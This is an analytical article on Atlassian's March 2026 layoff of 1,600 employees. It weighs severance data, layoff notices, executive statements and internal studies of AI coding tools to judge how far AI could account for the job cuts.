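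Australia probably lost more than its share of jobs, though not by much. The filing describes the workforce well before the layoff, but for Australians to have reached 30% of the staff by December 2025, Atlassian would have needed about 700 more of them than the filing lists. The whole company grew by only 813 people in the second half of that year, and some of those came with The Browser Company of New York.

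If Australia had a disproportionate share of Atlassian's engineers, a cut that fell mainly on engineers could produce this gap without anyone targeting Australia. The filing doesn't show whether it had such a share, because it divides the staff only into 436 managers and 3,252 professionals.

The cut was abrupt compared with the rate at which people resigned. During the reporting year, 320 permanent full-time employees in Australia resigned, and Atlassian hired 574 from outside. If it had stopped replacing people who resigned, losing 480 jobs at that rate would have taken about 18 months. Without similar headcounts for North America and India, it is impossible to say whether those regions lost more or less than their share.

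### Engineers' share

At least 56% of the jobs cut were in R&D. In June 2025, "over 50%" of employees worked in R&D, according to Atlassian's *TEAM 2025 Annual Report* (2025). That figure is too imprecise to show whether R&D staff were cut at a higher rate than other employees.

If R&D made up 51% of Atlassian's staff, it had about 7,000 people and lost 13% of them, while the rest of the company lost 10%. If it made up 56%, both lost just under 12%. A company with 60% of its staff in R&D would probably have given that number. R&D most likely lost jobs at the same rate as the rest of the company or somewhat faster. It accounted for most of the cuts mainly because it employed most of Atlassian's staff.

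The March 2026 layoff cut engineers, salespeople, administrators and support staff, while the July 2025 layoff fell almost entirely on customer support. The company had a specific explanation for cutting support jobs in 2025, but an explanation for March 2026 has to cover all of these kinds of work. LayoffCheck's *Atlassian Layoffs*, a page that compiles news reports, gives the minimum severance in 2025 as 12 weeks' pay, four weeks less than in March 2026.

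R&D at Atlassian is a wider category than "engineers", covering the design, testing and delivery of products as well as programming. R&D staff also build the company's billing and support systems, its online marketplace for add-ons and some of the software used by sales and marketing. The 900 could therefore include designers, testers and people who worked on internal software.

### What the severance payments show

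Atlassian's (2026) results for the March quarter are a second source. They divide the cost of severance and other termination benefits among the four functions in the company's income statement. The last column of the table compares each amount with what the function spent that quarter, excluding restructuring charges.

| Function | Severance | Share of all severance | Compared with the function's other spending |
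|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $105.0 million | 62% | 13% |
| Marketing and sales | $24.4 million | 14% | 6% |
| General and administrative | $24.0 million | 14% | 13% |
| Cost of revenue (mainly hosting and support) | $16.7 million | 10% | 7% |
| Total | $170.2 million | 100% | 11% |

R&D accounted for 62% of the money ($105.0 million of $170.2 million) and 56% of the people laid off (900 of 1,600). These shares are close enough to support the spokesperson's account of which jobs were cut.

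Dividing $170.2 million by 1,600 gives an average of about $106,000 a person. The 900 people in R&D averaged about $117,000, roughly a quarter more than the other 700, who averaged about $93,000. Higher salaries could explain the difference, since Atlassian based severance on weekly pay and software engineers usually earn more than support or office staff. Longer service could also contribute, but it would have to be much longer. On the same salary, someone with nine years at the company received 25 weeks' pay, a quarter more than the 20 weeks' pay for someone with four years. Stock-based compensation cannot be the reason, because the March charge included none.

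Part of the difference may come from the imprecision of "more than 900", which could mean 910 or 990. If the true number was about 987, R&D's share of the people laid off would also be 62%, and the average payment would be the same inside and outside R&D.

The overall average is rough for other reasons. Atlassian had to estimate part of the cost because it closed its books on 31 March, less than three weeks after the announcement, when it was still consulting staff in some countries. OpenCapital's *Severance accrual, current*, a page of data drawn from company accounts, shows about $76 million of severance still unpaid at that date, equal to 45% of the charge, although a few million dollars of it probably dated from earlier cuts. The estimate seems to have been about right, since Atlassian (2026) reported no further restructuring charge in its results for the June quarter. The number of departures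 is less certain than the cost. If it was 1,550, the average would rise to about $110,000.

An average of $106,000 per person is surprisingly high for the terms Atlassian announced. If a typical employee had four years' service and received 20 weeks' pay, it would imply a salary of about $276,000 a year, which is implausible for a group that included support staff and about 250 people in India. The charge must include costs beyond the basic package, such as healthcare and pay in lieu of notice. This makes it more likely that Atlassian paid for notice on top of the 16 weeks, at least in some countries.

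The severance figures are the only guide to who left outside R&D. If the average payment was the same in each department, about 260 of those 700 people worked in marketing and sales, 260 in administration and 180 in hosting and support. The number in support may be higher, because lower salaries there would mean smaller payments.

Administration, which usually includes finance, legal and HR, has had little attention in reports of the layoff, but its severance was as large a share of its spending as R&D's. Marketing and sales had the lowest share, which fits Atlassian's plan to spend more on selling to large companies. That share understates the cuts to sales, however, because the budget also pays for advertising. The share for cost of revenue is similarly lowered by hosting bills. Atlassian still cut some sales and marketing jobs while promising to invest in enterprise sales, so it was changing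 the kinds of sales jobs it wanted as well as the number.

### The American layoff notices

The layoff notices that American employers send to state governments give the number of workers, the location, the date and sometimes the job titles. *Atlassian US Layoffs*, a page that collects these notices, lists two from March 2026, one for 252 people in California and one for 63 in Washington state. Together they cover 315 of the 640 jobs cut in North America.

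Some of the other 325 were in Canada. Samfiru Tumarkin found no figure for Canadian job losses, but said LinkedIn listed more than 280 Atlassian employees there. If a tenth of them lost their jobs, the same share as across the company, nearly 300 of the 325 were in the United States. They may not appear in a notice because they worked remotely. Federal law generally requires notice when at least 50 people at one site lose their jobs, so an employer can lay off a few home workers in each of many states without having to report them.

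The Washington notice is the best available source on which jobs were cut. Nearly all of the 63 people it covers worked remotely, and about half were in engineering or data science, according to GeekWire. The Next Web describes "the majority" as remote employees in those fields, but "about half" is the safer figure because GeekWire is more precise and reports remote work and job field separately.

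Half of the 63 people in the notice is a slightly smaller share than R&D's 56% of the whole layoff. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because a product designer belongs to R&D but is not an engineer, while a data scientist may work in finance or marketing. The notice is consistent with the company-wide figures, but 63 people are too few to test them closely, and remote staff in one state may not be typical.

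GeekWire did not list the workers' individual titles or teams. LayoffTracker's record of the larger California notice gives only a San Francisco office address, the dates and the number of people. Atlassian has not said how many of the 1,600 were managers, how many were junior or senior staff, or which teams it closed or shrank. For most of the people who left, only a region and a broad function are public.

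### The work these jobs involved

Even without job titles, the work these departments do can be compared with what AI tools could plausibly take over. By the end of April 2026, for example, Atlassian itself was selling Rovo Dev in Jira, an agent that programmers can give routine tasks. The company's examples were security fixes, migrations (moving software to a newer system or version) and "feature-flag cleanups". A feature flag is a switch in the code that lets a company turn on a new feature for some users before others, and the cleanup is removing that switch once everyone has the feature.

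Programmers at a company with as much software as Atlassian do a lot of this work. It suits an AI agent because the goal is clear and automated tests can catch many of the mistakes. Other R&D work, such as deciding which features to build or settling a disagreement between two teams about a shared system, is harder to hand over completely. AI can help with the research and drafting, but a person still has to make the decision and take responsibility for it.

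Support and administration also include tasks that Atlassian was selling AI to do. Its Rovo Service agent answers employees' requests, resolves support tickets and handles the onboarding of new employees. Atlassian designed it for its customers' internal help desks, but answering Atlassian's own customers involves similar work. The company also offered tools that filter out unimportant alerts and estimate the risk of planned changes for engineers who keep online services running. Marketing staff could use Remix, another of its tools, to turn a written page into a chart or presentation. None of these products does the main work of an enterprise salesperson, which is negotiating large contracts and maintaining relationships with customers' managers.

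This list comes from Atlassian's marketing, so it may overstate how well the products work. It covers what Atlassian was selling a few weeks after the layoff, and the people who were laid off may have done other work. Rovo Dev's users approve every change before it goes into the product, and Atlassian describes Rovo Service as "human-supervised", so both tools leave some work for people, though perhaps for fewer of them.

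AI could reduce the number of people a team needs without taking over anyone's entire job. Cannon-Brookes told analysts in February that writing code takes up 20% to 30% of a developer's job. If AI halved that time, it would free 10% to 15% of a team's hours, which is similar to the roughly 12% or 13% of R&D staff that Atlassian cut. This doesn't show that AI caused the cuts, since a company can also use the extra hours to build more, but the size of the cut is compatible with fairly modest help from AI.

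The seniority of the people laid off would be better evidence of whether AI replaced their work than the total number of cuts. Teams often give routine fixes and migrations to their least experienced programmers, so one might expect a company replacing that work with AI to cut junior jobs first. Atlassian said it had tried to keep its graduates, which suggests otherwise. But those graduates may have been kept to supervise the AI agents that now do the routine work, and the layoff figures don't show whether they do that or still do the work by hand.

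## What executives said about AI doing the work

Five months before the layoff, Cannon-Brookes predicted that Atlassian would employ more engineers in the age of AI. He told Harry Stebbings on the 20VC podcast (*Atlassian CEO, Mike Cannon-Brookes on Why Everything is Overvalued*, 13 October 2025) that in five years "we'll have more engineers working for our company than we do today", according to Atlassian's account of the interview. The Next Web reported that he argued that creating technology is "not output-bound" and that the engineers would be more efficient.

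### Why cheaper software might mean more engineers

According to *Atlassian CEO, Mike Cannon-Brookes on Why Everything is Overvalued*, Video Highlight's automated summary of the episode, Cannon-Brookes began by arguing that demand for new technology is unlimited and that companies rarely finish their roadmaps, the plans for what to build next. If AI makes each feature cheaper to build, a company can build more features and try several versions of each.

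A lower cost also lengthens the list, because it makes more projects worth doing. Suppose a feature would bring in $800,000 but cost $1 million to build. A company would normally not build it, but if AI halved the cost, the feature would make a $300,000 profit. The economist William Stanley Jevons described a similar effect in 1865, when he observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

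Whether this creates jobs depends on how many more features a company builds. If each feature needs half as much labour, a company that builds twice as many features needs the same number of engineers as before. To need more engineers, as Cannon-Brookes predicted, it must build more than twice as many and be able to pay for them.

He made a slightly weaker prediction that December, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Atlassian CEO Mike Cannon-Brookes About Atlassian and AI*. If software costs half as much to write, he said, a company could make do with half the people, but competition means "I will need the same number of people" to produce better software. A company that only cut its costs would fall behind rivals that used AI to improve their products. But companies also compete for investors, and if rivals turn the savings into profit, shareholders may push other companies to do the same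 with smaller teams.

In the same interview he said customers had asked him whether other companies were using AI to replace "entire armies of people", and he had told them that nobody was. He said companies were using it to replace small parts of many processes, and an entire process in perhaps 1% of cases. He added that people should worry less about AI taking their job than about "someone who's really good at AI" taking it. Asked whether this was why Atlassian was hiring so many young people, he said, "Yes, I guess so", explaining that graduates already knew the tools.

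By early March 2026, Atlassian's CEO had turned the argument into a general rule about which jobs AI threatens. He discussed it in The a16z Show's *Atlassian CEO on the SaaS Apocalypse, AI Agents & What Comes Next* (2026), an interview with partners at the venture capital firm a16z, released on 6 March, five days before the layoff. According to TeamDay's *Atlassian CEO*, he called customer service "input-constrained", meaning that the amount of work depends on how many requests come in, so a company needs fewer people if AI helps them answer faster. He called engineering "output-constrained", because a company always wants more software than its engineers can produce. SaaStr, summarising an interview from the same period, wrote of engineering that "the headcount doesn't shrink".

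His labels changed, but the idea was the same. In October he called technology creation "not output-bound", meaning that there was no limit to the output a company could want. In 2026 he put engineering among the "output-bound" functions, meaning that the only limit was how much a company's engineers could produce.

Cannon-Brookes had a commercial reason to believe there would be more engineers, since Atlassian could then sell more seats. Still, he applied the forecast to his own company, where outsiders could later check it.

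### Four claims about AI in the March memo

The headline "Atlassian to cut 1,600 jobs amid AI push" could mean that AI was doing the work, that Atlassian wanted people with different skills, that it needed money for AI, or that AI had changed what investors wanted. Cannon-Brookes treated these claims differently in the memo.

| Claim | What he wrote | His position |
|---|---|---|
| AI now does work that people did | "Our approach is not 'AI replaces people'", but AI changes "the number of roles required in certain areas" | Rejects it as an approach, partly concedes it as an effect |
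| AI changes which skills Atlassian needs | AI changes "the mix of skills we need" | Asserts it |
| The cut pays for investment in AI | The aim is to "self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales" | Asserts it, without amounts |
| AI has raised what investors expect | The bar for a "great" software company has gone up | Asserts the higher bar, without naming AI or investors |

The first claim is the one most people cared about, and he raised it himself under the heading "Is AI replacing these roles?" Instead of answering yes or no, he described the company's approach and its belief that people and AI work best together. A company can believe this and still find, after giving every employee an AI assistant, that it needs fewer employees. His next sentences come close to saying this had happened. He wrote that AI does change the skills and the number of roles Atlassian needs, and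 that it would be "disingenuous" to pretend otherwise.

He wrote in the present tense, so he was describing an effect AI already had. In a memo announcing 1,600 job cuts, a change in "the number of roles" must mainly mean a reduction. But he did not name the "certain areas" or estimate how many of the 1,600 jobs were in them, so his statement would be true whether AI accounted for 50 of the cuts or 1,500.

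It is also unclear how AI changed the number of roles. Programmers with AI tools may have been finishing the same work in less time, which is what people usually mean by AI replacing jobs. Atlassian may also have moved money from older products to AI products and needed fewer people on the older ones, in which case AI would have changed the number of roles without doing anyone's work. The memo contains no example of a task that AI had taken over, so its wording fits both explanations.

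The claim about skills is clearer, and it matches what Cannon-Brookes had told Stratechery about people who are good at AI. It also explains a cut differently. If Atlassian needed different engineers rather than fewer, it couldn't just leave jobs empty after the layoff, and would have to hire some engineers from outside or retrain the people it kept. Cannon-Brookes wrote that the layoff was "primarily about adaptation", which puts skills and ways of working first. Near the top of the memo, however, he had said the purpose was to pay for AI and enterprise sales while strengthening the company's finances.

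To raise money, Atlassian could cut any job whose salary it would rather spend elsewhere, even one that AI could not do, while to adapt its skills it would have to choose people based on what they can do. He may well have had both aims, but the order in which he stated them doesn't show which one determined the size of the cut.

All he wrote about investors was that "things have changed" and that the bar had risen for growth, profitability, speed and value creation. He didn't link this to AI, but the fall in software shares that winter makes AI the obvious cause. AI could raise the bar for speed by making programmers faster, and for profitability by making investors doubt that growth would last.

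Atlassian was more guarded in the regulatory filing that accompanied the memo. It told investors that it was cutting jobs to "rebalance the Company" and speed up its work on "the future of teamwork in the AI era". It referred to AI as the current era and as something to invest in. In the filing's own description of the cuts, Atlassian did not mention AI changing the number of jobs, though it listed "long-term operational efficiency" among its aims. The founders had also used the word "rebalancing" for the 2023 layoff, without mentioning AI.

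Investors could also read the franker wording in the attached memo, but Atlassian "furnished" the memo to the regulator instead of filing it. American companies do this routinely, and it shields them from one kind of liability for misleading statements, although general fraud law still applies. The difference in wording may therefore reflect only lawyers' caution. Still, in the statement it made under the strictest legal standard, Atlassian did not claim that AI was doing employees' work.

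### Statements after the layoff

Cannon-Brookes opened the earnings call on 30 April by talking about growth, large customers and a future in which people would run "teams of agents", and did not mention the layoff (transcript, Atlassian, 2026). Gregg Moskowitz of Mizuho then asked about the fear that customers would need fewer seats. Cannon-Brookes replied, "We are not seeing any signal of seat compression from customers", and added that if anything the company was seeing the opposite.

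Seven weeks earlier he had written that AI was changing how many people Atlassian itself needed. Both statements can be true, since many of its customers work outside software and may be slower to change, but they are in tension. If AI had already reduced the number of engineers a software company needs, the many Atlassian customers that employ programmers should soon show some sign of it. If those customers were still adding programmers, Atlassian probably had reasons other than AI for employing fewer.

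Atlassian repeated the claim about funding in its shareholder letter that day, writing that savings from the restructuring were going back into AI and enterprise sales, Capital Brief reported. That statement describes where the money was going but not how many people the company planned to hire with it.

In the same month Atlassian also made its chief people officer, Avani Prabhakar, its AI enablement officer. Her group grew from 700 people in HR to more than 3,000 and took in IT, data science, customer technical support and customer engineering. That was probably over a fifth of the company after the layoff. Information Age's *Atlassian's CEO on why his IT team now reports to HR* (2026) quotes her calling AI "a cultural transformation first, and a technology shift second".

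On 29 September, Cannon-Brookes said on Decoder, a podcast from the technology site The Verge, that becoming more "AI native" had left him with two groups of projects. One covered people and included training them to use AI and to think differently about their work. The other covered systems and included connecting internal software to AI and managing the company's AI spending. He said he gave both groups to one executive because he had grown tired of "refereeing" arguments about which one a problem belonged in.

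He also discussed the layoff in that interview, going further than he had in the memo. He said that the markets had "changed in their view" of continual hiring in the technology industry, making explicit the investor pressure he had only hinted at in March. He also suggested that, with AI, companies may need fewer people in "input-bound functions" such as legal and customer service, but more in "creative output-bound functions" such as marketing and engineering.

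His prediction was about businesses in general, but it can be compared with Atlassian's own cuts. About 24% of the severance money went to people in the two categories that include legal and customer support. The other 76% went to people in research and development and in marketing and sales, which include the functions where he expected companies to need more people.

| Function | Needs under his rule | Share of severance | Severance compared with the function's other spending |
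|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | More people | 62% | 13% |
| Marketing and sales | More people, at least in marketing | 14% | 6% |
| General and administrative | Fewer people, at least in legal | 14% | 13% |
| Cost of revenue | Fewer people in support | 10% | 7% |

R&D accounts for a large share of the money partly because it is a large department. But the last column doesn't fit the rule either, since Atlassian cut R&D about as deeply as administration. The July 2025 support cuts fit it much better. If Cannon-Brookes was right about where AI reduces the need for people, most of the March cuts need another explanation.

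One possible defence is that departments are too broad a category because they combine different kinds of work. Some R&D work, such as bug fixes and migrations, is limited by how much comes in, and faster programmers shouldn't create more of it. Atlassian may have cut people who did this work and kept those who designed new products, but it has not published the job titles that would show whether it did.

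Cannon-Brookes also expected "role blending", in which a product manager, for example, does a bit more marketing and engineering. This could reduce the number of jobs in a way the input and output rule doesn't account for. If a product manager can use AI to build a simple prototype, the team may need less of an engineer's time. Role blending would also favour generalists, which fits the memo's stated preference for people with "transferable skills".

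He seemed to think that Atlassian had explained enough. He told Decoder that the company owed employees clarity about why it made a decision, but not "all of the details behind every decision", which he compared to sausage making. That is reasonable for most decisions, but here the details included which jobs AI had affected, and employees could not judge his explanation without them.

In October he discussed who is responsible for work done with AI. Atlassian had just launched its Agentic Multiplayer Protocol, a system that gives each AI agent a visible profile and a named human owner. Ang (2026), in *‘The accountability is with Mike’*, quotes him objecting to the idea that ChatGPT could be the author of an edit. "That's Mike using ChatGPT", he said. "It's not ChatGPT doing it." He thought a document's history should show who changed what and when, and that the person using the agent should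 be responsible for the result.

This is a sensible rule for a workplace, since an agent can't be disciplined for leaking a confidential document. It also affects how he talks about jobs, because if every piece of work belongs to the person who used the AI, then by definition AI never does the work. Yet one employee running several agents might finish what two employees used to do, and the company would still have a person accountable for all of it. The rule requires the company to keep some people but doesn't set how many.

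That month Cannon-Brookes was also still explaining why agents would not replace customers' employees any time soon, according to the headline of *'Working with AI isn't single player any more — it's multiplayer'* (Moore, 2026). Prabhakar told Dina (2026), in *'ROI is an outcome'*, that every Atlassian team had an "AI working agreement" setting out where its members could and could not use AI. For instance, product researchers must not put company information into an AI tool, and recruiters learn which decisions are theirs and which are the AI's.

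The recruiting example is unusually direct because Atlassian lets AI make some of the decisions in a human job. Prabhakar did not say which decisions, or whether the company employed fewer recruiters as a result. She presented AI as a change in how people work and said that ordering staff to use it was a "very bad start" for a company. Atlassian gave employees monthly AI allowances and tracked its heaviest users, so it was collecting information about how AI was changing jobs, even if it did not publish that information.

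### Whether the forecast and the cut contradict each other

The Next Web wrote that the October forecast "now reads rather differently" after the layoff. The argument behind the forecast gives the strongest reason to see a contradiction. If a software company always has more to build, and AI makes each engineer more productive, then engineers become more valuable to it and it should be reluctant to let them go. Atlassian instead cut more than 900 R&D jobs within five months of the forecast. According to an automated summary by Video Highlight, Cannon-Brookes also said in October that he felt most constrained by competition for talent, and that Atlassian had ample resources compared with its early days.

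He was probably already planning the layoff when the a16z interview came out in March, because a company needs time to choose 1,600 people across many countries and check the list for discrimination. He may have recorded the interview some weeks earlier, but listeners that week heard him describe engineering as work where AI leads to more output, and R&D then lost more jobs than any other department.

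His forecast could still prove right, because it was for 2030 and a company can shrink in one year and still be larger four years later. If R&D had about 7,000 people before the layoff and lost 900, it would need to grow by about 15% to return to its earlier size, or 3% a year until October 2030. Atlassian's total staff grew by more than 40% in a little over two years after the 2023 layoff, partly through acquisitions. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Atlassian Q1 2027* (2026) reports that the forecast that sent the shares down in November 2026 was for revenue growth of about 13.75% in FY27. Even that would leave room for R&D to grow by 3% a year.

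Circumstances also changed between the forecast and the layoff, as investors turned against software companies and Atlassian's shares lost more than half their value. A chief executive can sincerely believe that there is useful work for 7,000 people and still decide to pay for only 6,100, especially if he wants to spend more on computing power and salespeople.

The layoff therefore doesn't disprove the forecast, but this defence of the forecast weakens the memo. If Atlassian still had plenty of work for its engineers and cut them to save money or change the mix of skills, then AI doing their work can explain only a small part of the R&D cuts. If AI had reduced the number of engineers Atlassian needed, then the company had reached a limit on how much software it wanted to build, and the October argument was wrong for at least some of its teams. Cannon-Brookes could be right in both the forecast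 and the memo only if the R&D cuts fell mainly on routine work with a natural limit.

If Atlassian's revenue and profits keep growing over the next few years while its engineering staff stays below the October 2025 level, lack of money will no longer be a good explanation for the smaller team.

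## How much work AI was doing inside Atlassian

Before the layoff, Atlassian's engineers published trials of two AI tools they used in their own work, an agent that writes code and an assistant that reviews it. Both trials studied how engineers responded to the AI's output, but neither tested whether Atlassian could manage with fewer engineers. A March 2026 survey of its developers is more relevant to that question.

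### The coding agent

Atlassian called its coding agent HULA, short for "human-in-the-loop" agents. An engineer picks a Jira task and the code it concerns. An AI planner reads the task, lists the files that probably need changing and drafts a plan, which the engineer can edit or approve. A second AI agent then writes the code and runs it through programs that catch errors, revising it until the code passes or the agent runs out of attempts. If the engineer is satisfied, they open a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues check before merging it into the product.

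Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues (2024) report in *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* that Atlassian offered HULA to 260 staff in July 2024 and to 2,600 by mid-September. Over two months, the researchers tracked the 663 tasks on which engineers tried it.

| Stage | Tasks remaining | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer asked for a plan | 663 | 100% |
| AI produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
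| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 65% |
| AI produced code | 376 | 57% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 14% |
| Engineers merged the change | 56 | 8% |

Most of the failures came after the AI had written the code, when engineers went no further with three-quarters of the tasks. The 8% may understate HULA's usefulness, because engineers could copy the code and finish the task themselves. In a survey of 109 users, 61% agreed that the code was easy to understand and modify, but only 33% agreed that it solved the task accurately.

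HULA's share of Atlassian's total work was tiny. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* gives a later count of about 900 merged pull requests, while the company's engineers submitted more than 950,000 in 2024. (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues put the number of engineers at over 12,000, which looks more like Atlassian's entire staff at the time.) The trial is good evidence that AI was replacing almost no engineering work in 2024. But HULA ran on GPT-4, and coding agents improved enormously over the next 18 months, so the trial is poor evidence of how much work AI was doing by March 2026.

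### The code reviewer

The Rovo Dev code reviewer runs when an engineer opens a pull request. It collects the changed code, the engineer's description and the related Jira task, and passes them to a language model along with Atlassian's guidelines for reviewers. The model drafts comments, such as a warning that two functions have the same name. A second model discards comments that don't match the code. A third, which Atlassian trained on more than 50,000 earlier comments, discards those that engineers are unlikely to act on. The tool posts the rest, and people decide what to do about them.

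Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *RovoDev Code Reviewer*, studied a year of the AI code reviewer's use in more than 1,900 repositories (separate collections of a company's code). They counted a comment as successful if an engineer then changed the lines it referred to. In the last week they measured, 38.7% of the AI's comments were successful, compared with 44.45% of human reviewers' comments.

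They also compared about 43,600 pull requests that had AI comments with about 43,000 that had none. The median time from opening a pull request to merging it was 14.35 hours with AI comments, 31% less than the 20.73 hours without them. Human reviewers wrote an average of 2.87 comments per pull request in the first group and 4.45 in the second.

The researchers did not randomly assign AI comments to pull requests, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. As a check, they looked at weekly figures for the year before Atlassian made the tool widely available and the 24 weeks after. Merging times and the number of human comments both fell after the launch. That makes it more likely that the tool helped, though any other changes at Atlassian around then could have contributed.

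Time to merge is a poor measure of how many engineers a company needs, because a pull request often spends hours waiting for someone to look at it, and merging it six hours sooner does not save six hours of work. The drop in human comments is closer to a measure of labour saved. If the tool saved 1.58 comments on each of 950,000 pull requests a year, and each comment would have taken five minutes to write, it would have saved about 125,000 hours, the annual work of roughly 70 full-time engineers. The five minutes is a guess and excludes any time saved reading the code, but even at 15 minutes a comment the saving would equal the work of about 210 engineers, compared with the more than 900 R&D jobs Atlassian cut.

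Atlassian used the reviewer more widely after the trial. *HalluJudge* (2026), a paper on detecting the tool's false comments, reports that more than 4,000 of the company's engineers had used it for over a year. Atlassian's *How we cut PR cycle time with AI code reviews* describes the tool as the first reviewer on every pull request and says merging time fell by 45%, or "more than a full day", a larger reduction than in the trial. Those figures imply an original time of over 53 hours, so the company was probably not using the trial's median.

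### The hours developers said they saved

Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* (software development lifecycle) reports a survey of more than 6,200 of the company's developers from March 2026, the month of the layoff. Nearly all of them used Rovo Dev. The median user estimated that AI coding assistants saved them four to six hours a week.

If the average was similar, 6,200 developers saved between 24,800 and 37,200 hours a week. That is the work of 620 to 930 people working 40 hours a week, about as many as Atlassian laid off from R&D. This is the strongest published evidence that AI could have freed enough time to account for the R&D cuts.

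The figure still depends on people's own estimates. Atlassian warned that such estimates can be too high and preferred a more cautious figure of two to four hours, which at least 80% of Rovo Dev users reported reaching. That would be the work of 310 to 620 people. The timing may also have affected the answers, since employees have a reason to report that AI is going well when their company has just cut a tenth of its staff to become "AI-first".

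Saving hours doesn't automatically allow a company to cut jobs. Eight developers who each save five hours have together freed one working week, but the company can only cut one of their jobs if the other seven can take over that person's work. The developers may also have used the time for something else. In an earlier Atlassian survey of developers in general, respondents said they spent the hours they saved on code quality, engineering culture and documentation.

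Atlassian was still adding R&D staff in the last three months of 2025, which is odd if AI was already doing the work of hundreds of them. One explanation is that most of the savings came later. In a blog post about its HR data team, Atlassian wrote that its staff had gone from about 30,000 AI interactions a week in June 2025 to 5.3 million, counting chats, agent runs and AI-assisted edits. The average active user had 69 interactions a week in October 2025 and 429 in May 2026. Even if every employee had been active in October, the weekly total would have been only about a million, so most of the growth came after that.

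The post links the sharpest increases to two launches, one in February and one in April. AI use was therefore rising fast by March but had probably not reached its May level. Cannon-Brookes must have decided the size of the layoff before 11 March, based on what AI had done by then or what he expected it to do next.

He did have some data. Gradient Dissent's *What a $42B Software Co. Really Spends on AI Tools* (2026), a podcast interview with him from 20 January, advertised "a massive internal study on AI productivity" and a comparison of coding tools by more than 10,000 Atlassian engineers. That number looks too high for a company with roughly 7,000 people in R&D. The study means Atlassian was measuring AI's effect on output at least seven weeks before the layoff, but the company does not appear to have published the full results. According to CXOTalk's *AI transformation starts with skills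 not hiring*, Yehoshua, an Atlassian executive, later said the company judged its AI spending partly by pull requests per engineer and had seen a "huge uptick", but gave no figure.

### Support and office work by mid-2026

The most direct claim that AI was replacing human work concerns customer support. By July 2026, AI was resolving 38% of customers' support issues without human involvement, according to Atlassian's *Leading with Context* (2026), a report on the company's own use of AI. Engineers, by contrast, still had to check what coding agents wrote.

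AI probably saved less than 38% of the support team's time, because it tends to resolve the easy issues. If 38 of every 100 issues take ten minutes each and the other 62 take an hour, handing the 38 to AI saves only 9% of the team's time. Atlassian wrote that the change had freed its support engineers for complex problems. It did not say what share of issues AI had been resolving in March, or in July 2025, when it cut 150 jobs, mostly in support.

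The report gives hours for two other uses. A tool that groups related alerts about technical faults saved 839 engineering hours in a month. Atlassian equated that to eight full-time engineers, but at 160 hours a month each, it is closer to five. The company also expected automation in finance and legal work to free 19,000 hours a year once fully in place, or about ten or eleven jobs. Together, these savings would equal about 1% of the jobs Atlassian cut.

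Other numbers in the report are much larger and harder to interpret. More than 15,000 AI agents were active in a single month, each handling about 40 tasks a day, but a task could be anything from filling in a field to fixing a bug. One engineering team shipped four features without writing any code by hand and estimated that it worked 7.5 to 15 times faster. Atlassian had a strong incentive to pick its best examples, and these suggest what AI could do on a well-chosen project.

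"Superusers", roughly the 10% of employees in each function who use AI most, merged 19.5 times as many pull requests as other employees and closed 4.4 times as many Jira tasks. Atlassian adjusted the comparison for past performance and length of service. But an engineer who has more to build in a given month will also use more AI, so workload may explain some of the difference. The gap between 19.5 and 4.4 is also a reason not to treat pull requests as a count of finished work.

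The report also credits one superuser with raising a team's "performance" by 56%. Prabhakar, the people chief, described the same percentage to Dina as an increase in the team's AI adoption and usage. If her version is right, the figure measures the spread of AI use within the team, not the team's output.

Atlassian also reported that its developers rated software harder to test and release as AI wrote more of the code, because reviewers had more to check.

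### Two outside studies of programmers' output

Review also became a bottleneck at another software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. They reached the target in the tenth month.

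The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, adjusting for changes in output among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, to about 50% above the earlier level. The increase is less than a doubling because the method leaves out changes that affected the whole company. Longer hours accounted for at most a fifth of the increase. The new pull requests were also larger than the old ones, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

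Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. AI soon reviewed more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, although some problems in code take more than a few months to appear.

This is good evidence that AI could greatly increase engineers' output by the time of Atlassian's layoff. Atlassian's own gains may have been smaller. He and colleagues treat their result as closer to an upper limit than an average, because the company they studied didn't cap AI spending. They also found most of the gain in newer repositories and hardly any in old ones. Atlassian has been building Jira since the early 2000s, so it must have a lot of old code.

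Eastwood's MIT Sloan article, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. The study looked at a later stage of the process, finished software. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

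But developers using AI started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. The researchers attributed the gap to stages that still depended on people, such as reviewing and testing. They did not estimate how agents that work alone affected releases, so the 180% and 30% figures cover slightly different sets of tools. App stores also received more new apps from early 2025, with no matching rise in downloads.

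The two studies are compatible because a release can contain any number of merged changes. A company could double its pull requests and release only 30% more products. For Atlassian, product releases are the more important measure if customers pay for new features, but pull requests matter more if most of the work is maintenance.

### From higher output to fewer engineers

Suppose a company has 200 engineers who together finish 2,000 changes a month. Each engineer works 160 hours a month, so a change takes 16 hours on average. Engineers spend four of those hours writing code, in line with Cannon-Brookes's estimate of 20% to 30%, and the other 12 planning, reviewing, testing and releasing. If AI halves the writing time, a change takes 14 hours.

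| Situation | Changes wanted a month | Hours per change | Engineers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2,000 | 16 | 200 |
| AI, same demand | 2,000 | 14 | 175 |
| AI, demand up about 14% | 2,286 | 14 | 200 |
| AI, demand up 20% | 2,400 | 14 | 210 |
| AI, same demand, but checking takes 2 hours longer | 2,000 | 16 | 200 |

In the second row, the company can cut 25 jobs, or 12.5%, and still finish as much work. In the fourth, demand grows faster than output per engineer, so the company has to hire. Cannon-Brookes predicted in October 2025 that Atlassian would hire too. In the last row, AI saves no time overall, because reviewers spend as much extra time checking code as the programmers save writing it.

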